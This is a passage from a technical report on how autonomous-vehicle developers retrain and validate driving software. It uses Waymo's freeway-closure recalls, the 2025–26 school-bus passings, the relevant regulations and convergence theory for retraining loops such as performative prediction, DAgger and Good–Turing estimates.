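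After the remedy, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three Waymos entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic and drove briefly on the shoulder.

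California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with the company's sixth-generation system, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

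A staged rollout would have been a poor test of the November update. The whole fleet had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If Waymo had put the update on a tenth of its cars for two weeks and it had done nothing, there would still have been about a three-in-four chance of no incidents among those cars. Releasing it to the whole fleet revealed the problem in three days, partly because the incidents come in groups. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November, probably because many cars run the same software past the same cones. This grouping also makes a few weeks without incidents weaker evidence of a fix than if the same number of incidents occurred independently.

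### What the cars stop recording

Each limit made the fleet safer by keeping the cars out of conditions in which they failed, but it did not improve how the software handled floods or closed lanes. Incidents fell, and a team that judged its data engine by incidents per million miles could mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

The limit also stops the fleet from recording the footage engineers need to fix the fault. A car that stays in the depot during heavy rain doesn't film flooded roads, so neither triggers nor random sampling can collect those clips.

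Suppose a fleet passes 500 separate lane closures a week, and the developer wants to show that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000. The fleet would have to pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake, which takes six weeks. Suppose the fleet is then banned from freeways, except for 20 test cars with trained drivers that together pass 20 closures a week in ordinary driving. The same test would take almost three years.

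Engineers can shorten this by sending test cars to closures. Road agencies announce many of them, so if each of the 20 test cars drove past five different closures a night, five nights a week, they would restore the fleet's old rate of 500 a week. Waymo may be doing this now, since the DMV's order still allows some testing. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), the company said testing with trained specialists would continue. But the announced closures are also the ones a list can handle. Test drivers are less likely to come across an unannounced closure that a crew set up an hour ago, and they will often take over before the software finishes making its mistake.

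Floods are harder to find on purpose. They are rare and brief, and sending cars into them is dangerous. Engineers can flood a test track or generate water in a simulator, but they still need some real floods for comparison. This could explain why the first construction remedy took about four weeks while there is still no flood remedy. Waymo may also have been under more pressure to fix the construction problem, because losing freeways makes many trips slower, while staying off a few roads in heavy rain does Waymo little harm.

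The DMV's order also makes evidence harder to collect. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The most convincing evidence would be many driverless freeway miles with no intrusions, which Waymo can no longer collect in California. It could have kept collecting them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where its cars used freeways (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo paused there too, which is the right choice while the fault remains, but it leaves supervised driving, simulation and old recordings as the main sources of evidence.

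A developer can lift a driving restriction in steps, much as it releases software. It could first allow freeways only in daytime, on stretches with no announced roadwork, and with remote staff watching. Each step provides some data at a lower risk than lifting the whole restriction at once.

### What the rules ask of an update

Regulators and standards bodies treat a retrained model very differently. The table gives the position in December 2026.

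| Rule or standard | Force | Fresh evidence after an update |
|---|---|---|
| US federal recall law | Binding once the maker finds a safety defect | Neither module nor whole system |
| California deployment permit | Binding in California | Whole system, if the maker wants to widen the operating conditions |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding where adopted, including the EU | The maker's own tests of the update, plus a check of which other systems it affects |
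| UN drafts on automated driving | Not yet in force | Whole system, for significant changes |
| China's 2025 notice | Binding | The updated function; official approval for automated driving |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Whole driving function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Changed AI module and its data |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Whole system, with reuse of evidence that the change doesn't affect |

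**United States.** A manufacturer doesn't need NHTSA's permission to release driving software. If it decides that the software has a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days and then describe the remedy. NHTSA's letters also require eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, but these mainly count how many vehicles have received the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all in two weeks, so this count can reach 100 percent in that time, but it doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

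A recall can come after the fix. On 19 November, Waymo also recalled its cars over a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update that addressed the problem on 6 November. NHTSA can question a remedy later, as it is now doing with Waymo's 2025 school-bus update.

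California is stricter about where the cars drive. CPUC (2026), the state commission that regulates robotaxi passenger services, explains that a manufacturer must state its operating conditions when it applies to the DMV for a permit. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. A company therefore has to make a case to a regulator before adding freeways, but it may not have to if it retrains its detector and keeps the same conditions, although the retraining could matter more for safety.

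United Nations Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates in general. The manufacturer needs an audited process for managing them. For each update, it must record which systems could be affected and confirm that the update passed verification and validation. If the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state. The regulation doesn't specify how to test a neural network, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with one average score.

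The UN's draft rules on automated driving would require much more: an audited safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is safe enough), physical tests, and monitoring after release. A UN working party endorsed the drafts in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations planned to vote on them in June. New regulations under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so these rules would not be binding before about the start of 2027 even if the vote happens on schedule. The United States belongs instead to a parallel 1998 agreement, under which a country that votes for a global rule starts its own process for adopting it.

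**China.** In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars that requires carmakers to test over-the-air updates adequately and register them with the authorities before release. Updates to automated-driving functions also need the ministry's approval, which is the clearest requirement for permission before release among the rules here. That April, officials reportedly told carmakers to stop trying out unfinished driver-assistance features on customers. The line between such a trial and the first stage of a staged rollout is unclear, so a company releasing an update in China would need to be sure the version was finished before the first customer got it.

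The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in glare. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and work to shrink the hazardous groups. Restricting the driving function is one of the accepted measures, so Waymo's weather limits fit the standard well. After a change, developers have to reassess the hazards of the driving function in its intended conditions as well as the detector's score.

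ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, comes closest to covering the data engine, because it addresses the AI component and how developers specify, collect and check its data. Reis and colleagues list three reasons it gives why a dataset may stop being suitable, and all three apply to a fleet whose driving is restricted. Data can become outdated as traffic and roads change, as freeway recordings do during a long pause in freeway driving. Data from one system may not suit another, so clips from Waymo's fifth-generation cars may be less useful for the sixth generation's different sensors. A dataset can also be biased, as it will be if the cars never drive in heavy rain.

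UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, calls for a safety case covering the complete vehicle and its operation. When the software or operating conditions change, the developer has to work out which parts of the safety argument the change undermines and replace the evidence for them. For a retrained perception model, that would usually mean new conformance figures and closed-loop tests, while the evidence about the brakes could stay. Under the standard, the developer sets the acceptable level of risk, and so has to decide how many closed lanes the cars must handle correctly before they return to the freeway.

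## A worked case: Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. On most roads, drivers in both directions must stop until the arm folds away. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule dozens of times. Waymo's filings, bus cameras and two federal agencies provide enough detail to trace the case through the steps of a data engine. The only cause on record, however, was not a failure to see the bus.

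### An old rule and a new way of predicting

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a rule that moved the car out of the way if the software estimated that it was holding up a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The old rule then made the car drive on with the bus's stop arm still out.

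The filing describes a software change but doesn't mention retraining a perception network or the cars misreading the bus. The rule could cause this failure only if the car was already yielding, so perception had presumably recognised the bus. The failure came from an assumption that prediction would not classify a waiting car as obstructing a bus that is loading children, and more pictures of school buses would not have fixed that. The assumption is much like a perception contract, except that it lies between prediction and the rule that uses it.

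Such a rule is also sensitive to errors, because the software keeps checking it while the bus is stopped. Suppose it checks once a second and wrongly finds an obstruction 1 percent of the time. Over a 30-second stop, the chance of at least one wrong result is 26 percent if the errors are independent. Real errors would cluster together, which lowers the figure, but a prediction model with a good average score could still fail at many stops.

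Rerunning stored failures, one of the checks described earlier for a changed module, would not have helped, because Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with this release. Another check, listing everything that depends on prediction, should have turned up the priority-vehicle rule. Engineers could then have replayed old recordings of cars waiting at school buses. Any plan by the new software to pull away while the recorded car waited would have been an error, which engineers could have spotted without a simulator. If the software made this error at one stop in 1,000, replaying 3,000 recorded stops would have given a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once.

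Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and may well have had that many recordings. New driving would have been a worse source because the weeks before 20 August fall mostly in the school holidays. Waymo hasn't said whether it ran such a test.

### From the first event to the last updated car

The first event Waymo traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus's arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring logged the event, and the car received no citation. According to the filing, Waymo "subsequently" determined that this was the first such event, so engineers probably didn't recognise the pattern at the time.

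On the same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo at a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street on the bus's right, stopping, and then driving around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the road past the stop arm. This may be the event in Waymo's filing, although the filing describes the car as slowing rather than stopping. Waymo's explanation is plausible, because the bus could look like an obstruction to a car beside its front corner.

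NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media report. It thought similar earlier incidents were likely, given how far the fleet drives. That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo acted only once the public pressure started. The filing doesn't give the day of the analysis, so it doesn't show whether the monitoring or the news prompted it.

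On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a hotfix, a repair sent out ahead of the normal schedule. It reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. The updated software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out over getting out of another vehicle's way. The release also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which the filing doesn't describe.

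Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. A staged rollout to a tenth of the fleet would probably have missed the fault, since those cars would have had about one citation every six weeks. Waymo's monitoring logged the first event quickly, but the fault was so rare for any one car that engineers needed weeks of driving by the whole fleet to see a pattern.

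On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the problem and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue one on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed attempts at a fix, but the filing describes only one fix, because the recall's remedy is the November update.

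### What the cameras on the buses found

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. After the Atlanta video, the district searched its footage for Waymos. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, none of the district's bus drivers had reported any Waymos.

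By 20 November the district had found 19 passings since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, because the rollout had only begun that day. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

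Waymo told an Austin television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the district's numbers are weak evidence of that. The district found five more passings between 20 November and mid-January, a period of about five school weeks excluding holidays. At the old rate there would have been seven or eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in four. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin, which would raise the number of buses its cars met, so the count could understate any improvement.

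The reassuring letter went out on the day the first car received the update, before Waymo could know whether the fix worked. By the same arithmetic, if the fix did nothing and passings continued at 1.5 a week, there would still be a 22 percent chance of a week without any and a 5 percent chance of two such weeks in a row.

The public counts also don't fit a single cause. At least seven of Austin's 19 passings are missing from Waymo's list of 12 citations. A few of those may have gone uncited. But the district counted from the first week of classes in August, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six passings in Atlanta since May. Any passing before 22 September had some other cause, unless Waymo missed earlier events of the same kind. Waymo's phrase "increased rates" also suggests that the rate was already above zero.

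Koopman makes a stronger case from the videos. He writes that in many of them the Waymo doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, while the filing describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on. The district's head of transportation also said that some of the cars didn't stop at all. Koopman adds that the cars that did stop before driving on were generally not moving out of a bus's way. This objection is weaker, because the fault only required the software to estimate that a car was blocking something, whether or not it was.

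A car that never slows could have missed the bus, recognised it but misread its lights and arm, or applied the wrong traffic rule for that road. The first two are perception failures, but the third is not. The videos come from the bus, so they don't show which of these happened, but Waymo could find out from its own logs.

An in-car trigger that fires when the car detects an extended stop arm and then drives past it would catch every instance of the documented fault, but it would never fire when perception had missed the arm. The cameras on the buses don't depend on the car's perception, and the district gave Waymo copies of the violations. For any violation with a time and place, engineers could pull the car's own recording of that moment, if Waymo had kept it.

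### Whether people do better

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The district issues thousands of such violations a year, so Waymo's share is tiny. Koopman replies that Waymo's fleet is also tiny, at about 200 cars in Austin by his estimate, so its 24 passings amount to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for other cars. About 98 percent of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second, whereas every Waymo runs the same software and repeats the same mistake.

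Koopman's comparison is per car, which is unfair to Waymo because its cars drive more. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles a week for each robotaxi, more than four times what a typical American car drives. Per mile, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about threefold. Even that is a guess, because a fair comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group met.

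In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, how its software detects and classifies stopped buses, and what part remote assistance plays. Waymo's answers are not public. Without the number of encounters, outsiders can't tell whether Austin's 1.5 passings a week meant one failure in 100 stops or one in 10,000.

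Waymo also pointed out that no collision had resulted, and that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Neither fact is strong evidence of how safe the cars are around stopped school buses. Austin and Atlanta had roughly thirty passings in total, and thirty passings without a collision are compatible with a collision in one passing out of ten. The crash record averages over millions of miles with no school bus.

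### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. Waymo called it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The head of transportation told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

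Waymo collected these edge cases in the most direct way, by arranging the scene and recording it. The later violations don't show that the collection failed, because a full pass through the retraining loop probably takes more than a few weeks, and no public document shows whether or when Waymo ran the recordings through it.

The choice of buses made sense if the problem was perception. Lights differ between manufacturers in position, brightness and flash pattern, and a network that had seen few examples of one pattern could learn it from a short recording session. But most of the footage would be near-duplicates. At ten frames a second, two cars recording for four hours produce 288,000 frames of seven buses in one place, probably on one day, so a model could learn to recognize the parking lot as easily as the lights.

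The session probably also lacked most of what makes a stopped school bus difficult to handle on a street. A car may approach at 35 mph, a passing van may hide the stop arm, the low sun of a December morning may be behind the lights, and other drivers may ignore the bus. Staff can stage some of these conditions, but only the ones they think of. Such recordings are best used to supplement data from ordinary encounters, which Waymo's cars presumably have in large numbers on school days, including the many in which they stop correctly.

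Koopman sees the extra data as a sign of a deeper problem. He has long predicted that end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network does most of the driving, would improve ordinary driving but make edge cases hard to fix. He speculates that a switch to it caused the school-bus failures. Waymo's filing neither confirms nor rules this out. The documented fault came from an explicit rule applied to a prediction, and engineers could repair it by changing which rule takes priority. That is easier in software with explicit rules than in a single trained network, so this fault gives his prediction little support, though the cars that didn't slow down might support it.

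### The passing of 12 January

The best-documented later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations, published preliminary findings on it in March 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo heading east was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind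 the Waymo followed, and nobody was hit.

All affected cars had the November fix by then, but it governs how the software ranks its own rules, so it could hardly have prevented this error. The car stopped and checked with an agent, as it should have, but the agent answered wrongly. The NTSB hasn't said why. Three cars had driven between the Waymo and the bus before the software sent its question, and a fourth passed before the reply, so traffic may have hidden the arms or made the bus look inactive. A flashing light is also dark for part of each cycle, which matters if an agent sees a still image or delayed video.

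Five human drivers also passed this bus. Shadow mode could treat their driving as evidence that the way was clear, and a model trained to imitate people would learn from them to drive on. If a developer also used remote agents' answers as labels, the clip would enter the training set as a bus with its signals off. Waymo hasn't said whether it uses the answers this way. It is safer to let an agent's "No" release the car only if perception doesn't report an extended arm. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, for instance behind a broken-down bus, but the delay from a wrong "Yes" is less serious than the risk to a child from a wrong "No".

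Before this happened, NHTSA had suspected that remote assistance played a role. On 3 December it had asked when each car requested help and by what criteria an agent may let the car proceed.

The incidents therefore include at least two kinds of failure with a known mechanism and one without, and collecting more images of buses would help with each to a different degree:

| What happened | Evidence | Would more bus images help? |
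|---|---|---|
| The car yielded, then drove on to avoid blocking another vehicle | Waymo's recall filing | No. The ranking of the rules had to change |
| The car stopped and a remote agent answered wrongly | NTSB, preliminary | Partly, if the software became sure enough not to ask |
| The car passed without visibly slowing | Koopman and the district, from the videos | Perhaps, if perception missed the lights or the arm |

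### Keeping the cars away from buses

While the cause remained unclear, Waymo could have limited where and when its cars drove. The district asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the software was reliable, but Waymo declined. When it announced the recall on 5 December, Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

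The request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests several narrower limits Waymo could have tried. School districts publish their stops and times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the cars could avoid buses that are loading. The cars could also treat every stopped school bus as active, whatever its lights show.

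The last idea would require less of perception. The software would only have to recognise a school bus, which is large and yellow, and it could do that more often than it can judge whether a small arm is out or a light is flashing. This would also cover the January incident, because the car would not have needed to ask a question. The drawback is that cars would wait behind parked buses, perhaps for a long time, and would need some way to leave. The change also wouldn't have prevented the documented fault, in which the car had already yielded and another rule overrode the wait.

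Keeping the cars away entirely would have prevented nearly all of the passings but, like the freeway limits, would also have prevented the collection of evidence on whether a fix works. Koopman proposes keeping trained drivers in the cars near school buses until that evidence is available. This seems affordable for a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, at least during the hours the district named. He argues more generally that a robotaxi should handle each specific situation at least as safely as a careful, competent driver would. For stopped school buses, that is a better test than a citywide average because the correct action is always clear and the victims would be children.

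### The second investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA says most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

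A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't by itself mean that the rate stayed the same, because that period is much longer. If the cars passed 1.5 buses a week in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 0.5 a week in the about 35 school weeks since, there would be about 14 incidents before and 18 after, even though the rate had fallen by two thirds.

NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, but the public counts allow a rough estimate. Austin knew of 16 passings by 18 November 2025, and the latest of Atlanta's six was on 11 November, so about 22 happened before the fix was complete. For most of the incidents NHTSA counted to have come after the fix, it must know of at least 23 later ones. Austin's mid-January count accounts for about eight of those. So unless NHTSA left out some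 of the early incidents, it knows of roughly 15 or more passings after the fix that are missing from every published count.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If the cameras and ticketing in Austin carried on as before, this is good evidence that the cars' behavior there changed. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At the winter's rate of about one passing a week, 20 weeks without a citation would almost never happen by chance. The Austin rate would now be below about one passing every seven weeks, with 95 percent confidence. It is weaker evidence about cities whose buses have no cameras, where a passing seldom leads to a citation. Even the first event in Waymo's filing didn't lead to one.

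Both statements can be true, because later incidents may have gone uncited, or nearly all of them may have happened between 17 November and the end of March, which is about 15 school weeks. In the second case, there were at least 23 in those 15 weeks, compared with about 22 in a somewhat longer period before the fix. The fleet was growing, so the rate per mile may have fallen somewhat. But the November software would have made little difference to the number of passings, and whatever stopped them would have come later. It could have been a newer release, perhaps trained on the parking-lot recordings, or a change to remote assistance, or a limit on where the cars go, but the cause isn't given in any filing.

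Waymo also said that it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Recall 25E084 describes one faulty release and one remedy. Waymo has probably replaced that remedy several times since, so NHTSA's query may end in a ruling on software that no car still runs.

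## Judging whether repeated updates converge

A developer that updates its software every few weeks will fix some faults and introduce others, as Waymo did with school buses. Whether the faults ever run out depends on how much each update changes the situations the cars get into, and on how many kinds of edge case nobody has collected yet. If each update changes those situations less than the last one did, the training data gradually comes to match them. But the number of uncollected kinds of edge case depends mostly on the world, so it can stay large even after the cars' own driving has stopped changing.

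### How far each update moves the data

Suppose engineers track one number, the distance from a crossing at which the cars start slowing for a pedestrian. The first recordings come from cars that start at 30 metres. A model trained on them makes the cars start at 38 metres, so the new recordings differ from the old ones by 8 metres. Retraining on the new recordings changes the model, which changes the driving again. If k is the ratio of each shift to the one before, then:

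next shift = k × last shift

With k = 0.5, the shift of 8 metres shrinks to 4, 2 and 1, and the cars settle at 46 metres. With k = 1.2, it grows to 9.6 and then 11.5, so the mismatch between the training data and the approaches the cars meet grows with each version. If each update overcorrects the last, k is negative. With k = −1.2, the distance goes from 38 metres to 28.4 and then to 39.9.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Performative Prediction*. They study models whose predictions change the data they later train on. For example, a bank's high estimate of default risk raises the interest rate, which in turn raises the risk. In their theorem, k is at most εβ/γ, where ε is how far the data moves per unit change in the model's parameters, β is how sensitive the training signal is to changes in the data and the parameters, and γ is how sharply the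 training loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to one stable model, meaning the model that best fits the data it produces. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

The theorem requires a loss function with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this requirement but sets a stricter limit on how fast the data may shift, and shows convergence to a small region around a stable model. Both results also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true of a fleet that goes through winter and keeps adding cities.

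Repeated updates can converge on a model that predicts badly. Suppose a network predicts whether a car in the next lane will cut in. When it puts the chance at 50 percent or more, the planner closes the gap and nobody can cut in. When the estimate is lower, the planner leaves the gap open and somebody always takes it. If engineers retrain only on the latest round, the network learns that nobody cuts in, then that everybody does, and alternates forever. If they retrain on all rounds together, its estimate settles near 50 percent, which is stable but predicts no better than a coin toss.

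*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the crossing example with k = −1.2, training on the average of all rounds gives 38 metres, then 33.2, then 33.5, and the distance settles at about 33.6.

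With k = 1.2, the average only slows the drift. The cars start slowing at 43 metres in the third round, 58 in the tenth and 99 in the hundredth. By then each release adds only about 20 centimetres, too little for engineers to notice, but the distance keeps growing. On a real street, sight lines would eventually stop it. When engineers keep all the data, smaller shifts from one release to the next are therefore weak evidence of convergence, and they also need to compare the latest version with one from several years earlier.

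Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove the condition on k in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They consider learners with "no regret", whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. For any such learner, they prove that a random mixture of all its versions is stable, however the data responds to the model. A single stable model may not exist, or may be infeasible to compute. For a fleet, using the mixture would mean installing a randomly chosen past version in each car, which no developer would do because old versions have known faults. The result explains why retraining on all accumulated data tends to prevent runaway feedback, but it doesn't guarantee that the newest version is stable on its own.

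No company has published an estimate of k. For an update that only improves perception, k is probably well below 1, since leaves and fog don't depend on how the car drives. It could be larger for planner updates, and larger still where other drivers adapt to the cars.

### Dataset aggregation

The best-known proof that a loop of this kind can work comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the problem that a model's small mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never reached. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision 0.1 percent of the time in situations the expert reaches, and a drive consists of 100 decisions. If the model can recover from mistakes, it makes about 0.1 mistakes per drive. If each mistake leads to unfamiliar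 situations and more mistakes, the upper bound on mistakes per drive rises to 10, because it grows with the square of the number of decisions.

Their remedy, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), has four steps:

1. The expert drives, and a model trains on the recordings.
2. The model drives. The expert labels every situation it reaches with what the expert would have done there.
3. The new labels go into the dataset with all the earlier ones, and a new model trains on everything.
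4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, engineers keep whichever version does best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues prove that at least one version in the sequence makes nearly as few errors when it drives as the best single model could make on all the collected data. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions in a drive.

In a racing game where a kart can fall off the track, training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. A lap produced about 1,000 training examples, so the theorem's guarantee would require roughly a thousand rounds, far more than DAgger needed. In a Super Mario game, the model trained only on the expert kept getting stuck against obstacles, because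 the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the recordings never showed how to get over one from right beside it.

A fleet meets some of these conditions. Shadow mode corresponds to the expert-only training that stopped improving in both games, because the candidate model isn't driving. When a driver supervises the software, the model encounters situations that result from its own driving, but the driver shows the right action only after taking over.

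In driverless service, the model does all the driving, so it encounters the situations its own decisions lead to, including the aftermath of its mistakes, but there is no expert in the car to correct it. For perception, an offline labeller can act as the expert, except where it shares the car's blind spots. For driving decisions, a company has to generate a better action afterwards, as Waymo does when its Critic flags poor driving.

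Triggers cause a further problem because a fleet labels only the clips they select, whereas Ross and colleagues label every situation in each sampled drive. Random sampling would in principle make the labelled data representative of what the cars encounter, but it would require labelling a lot of uneventful driving.

The guarantee is also relative to the best a model can do with the available camera. If no model can detect a grey car in a washed-out image, the loop may converge to a model that still breaks the perception contract. The guarantee covers only the average error of one version in the sequence, whereas a developer normally releases the latest version and needs it to work in each condition.

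### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

Even if the driving has settled, the cars may keep meeting new kinds of edge case. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen with I. J. Good and Alan Turing's method. Suppose engineers have sorted 1,000 events collected by the fleet into kinds, and 120 are each the only one of their kind. Then about 120 / 1,000 = 12 percent of future events will be of a kind that nobody has collected.

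If one event is removed from the collection, its kind is missing from the other 999 only when it is one of the 120 singletons. That is true of 12 percent of the events, so the next event to arrive should be of a new kind about 12 percent of the time.

The same method covers kinds seen only a few times. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general problem as estimating the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen exactly a given number of times. If 50 kinds appear twice in the collection, about 2 × 50 / 1,000 = 10 percent of future events will be of kinds the developer has seen only once. Together with the 12 percent from kinds never seen, more than a fifth of future events would have at most one earlier example to train on.

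*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For 1,000 events that is a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so 12 percent is easy to tell from 20 percent but hard to tell from 10. Ohannessian and Mossel prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value without further assumptions about the distribution. A developer can learn that new kinds are rare, but not reliably whether they make up one event in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

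The method also assumes independent events from a fixed distribution, and a fleet can easily violate this. If a second robotaxi films the same 120 singletons, the collection grows to 1,120 clips with no singletons, and the estimate falls to zero although the fleet has encountered nothing new. Engineers should therefore count incidents rather than clips. The trigger problem applies here too, because kinds that never set off a trigger are missing from both the collection and the estimate.

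The hardest choice is what counts as a kind. If "stop sign behind leaves" is one kind, the fleet has seen it thousands of times. If the definition includes the species of tree, the angle of the sun and whether the road is wet, nearly every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect in data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. The share of the data in categories with fewer than five examples rose as they refined 14 activities into 44 and then 78 categories by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and it reached about 95 percent with still finer categories.

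Pal and colleagues found about 95 percent in hospital records too, and conclude that the method works across fields. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because the records covered only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, and almost any fine sorting of so few cases would give a high figure. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give no weight to categories that never appeared. Their idea of weighting each category by its danger is useful for a fleet, because a new kind of litter matters less than a new kind of pedestrian.

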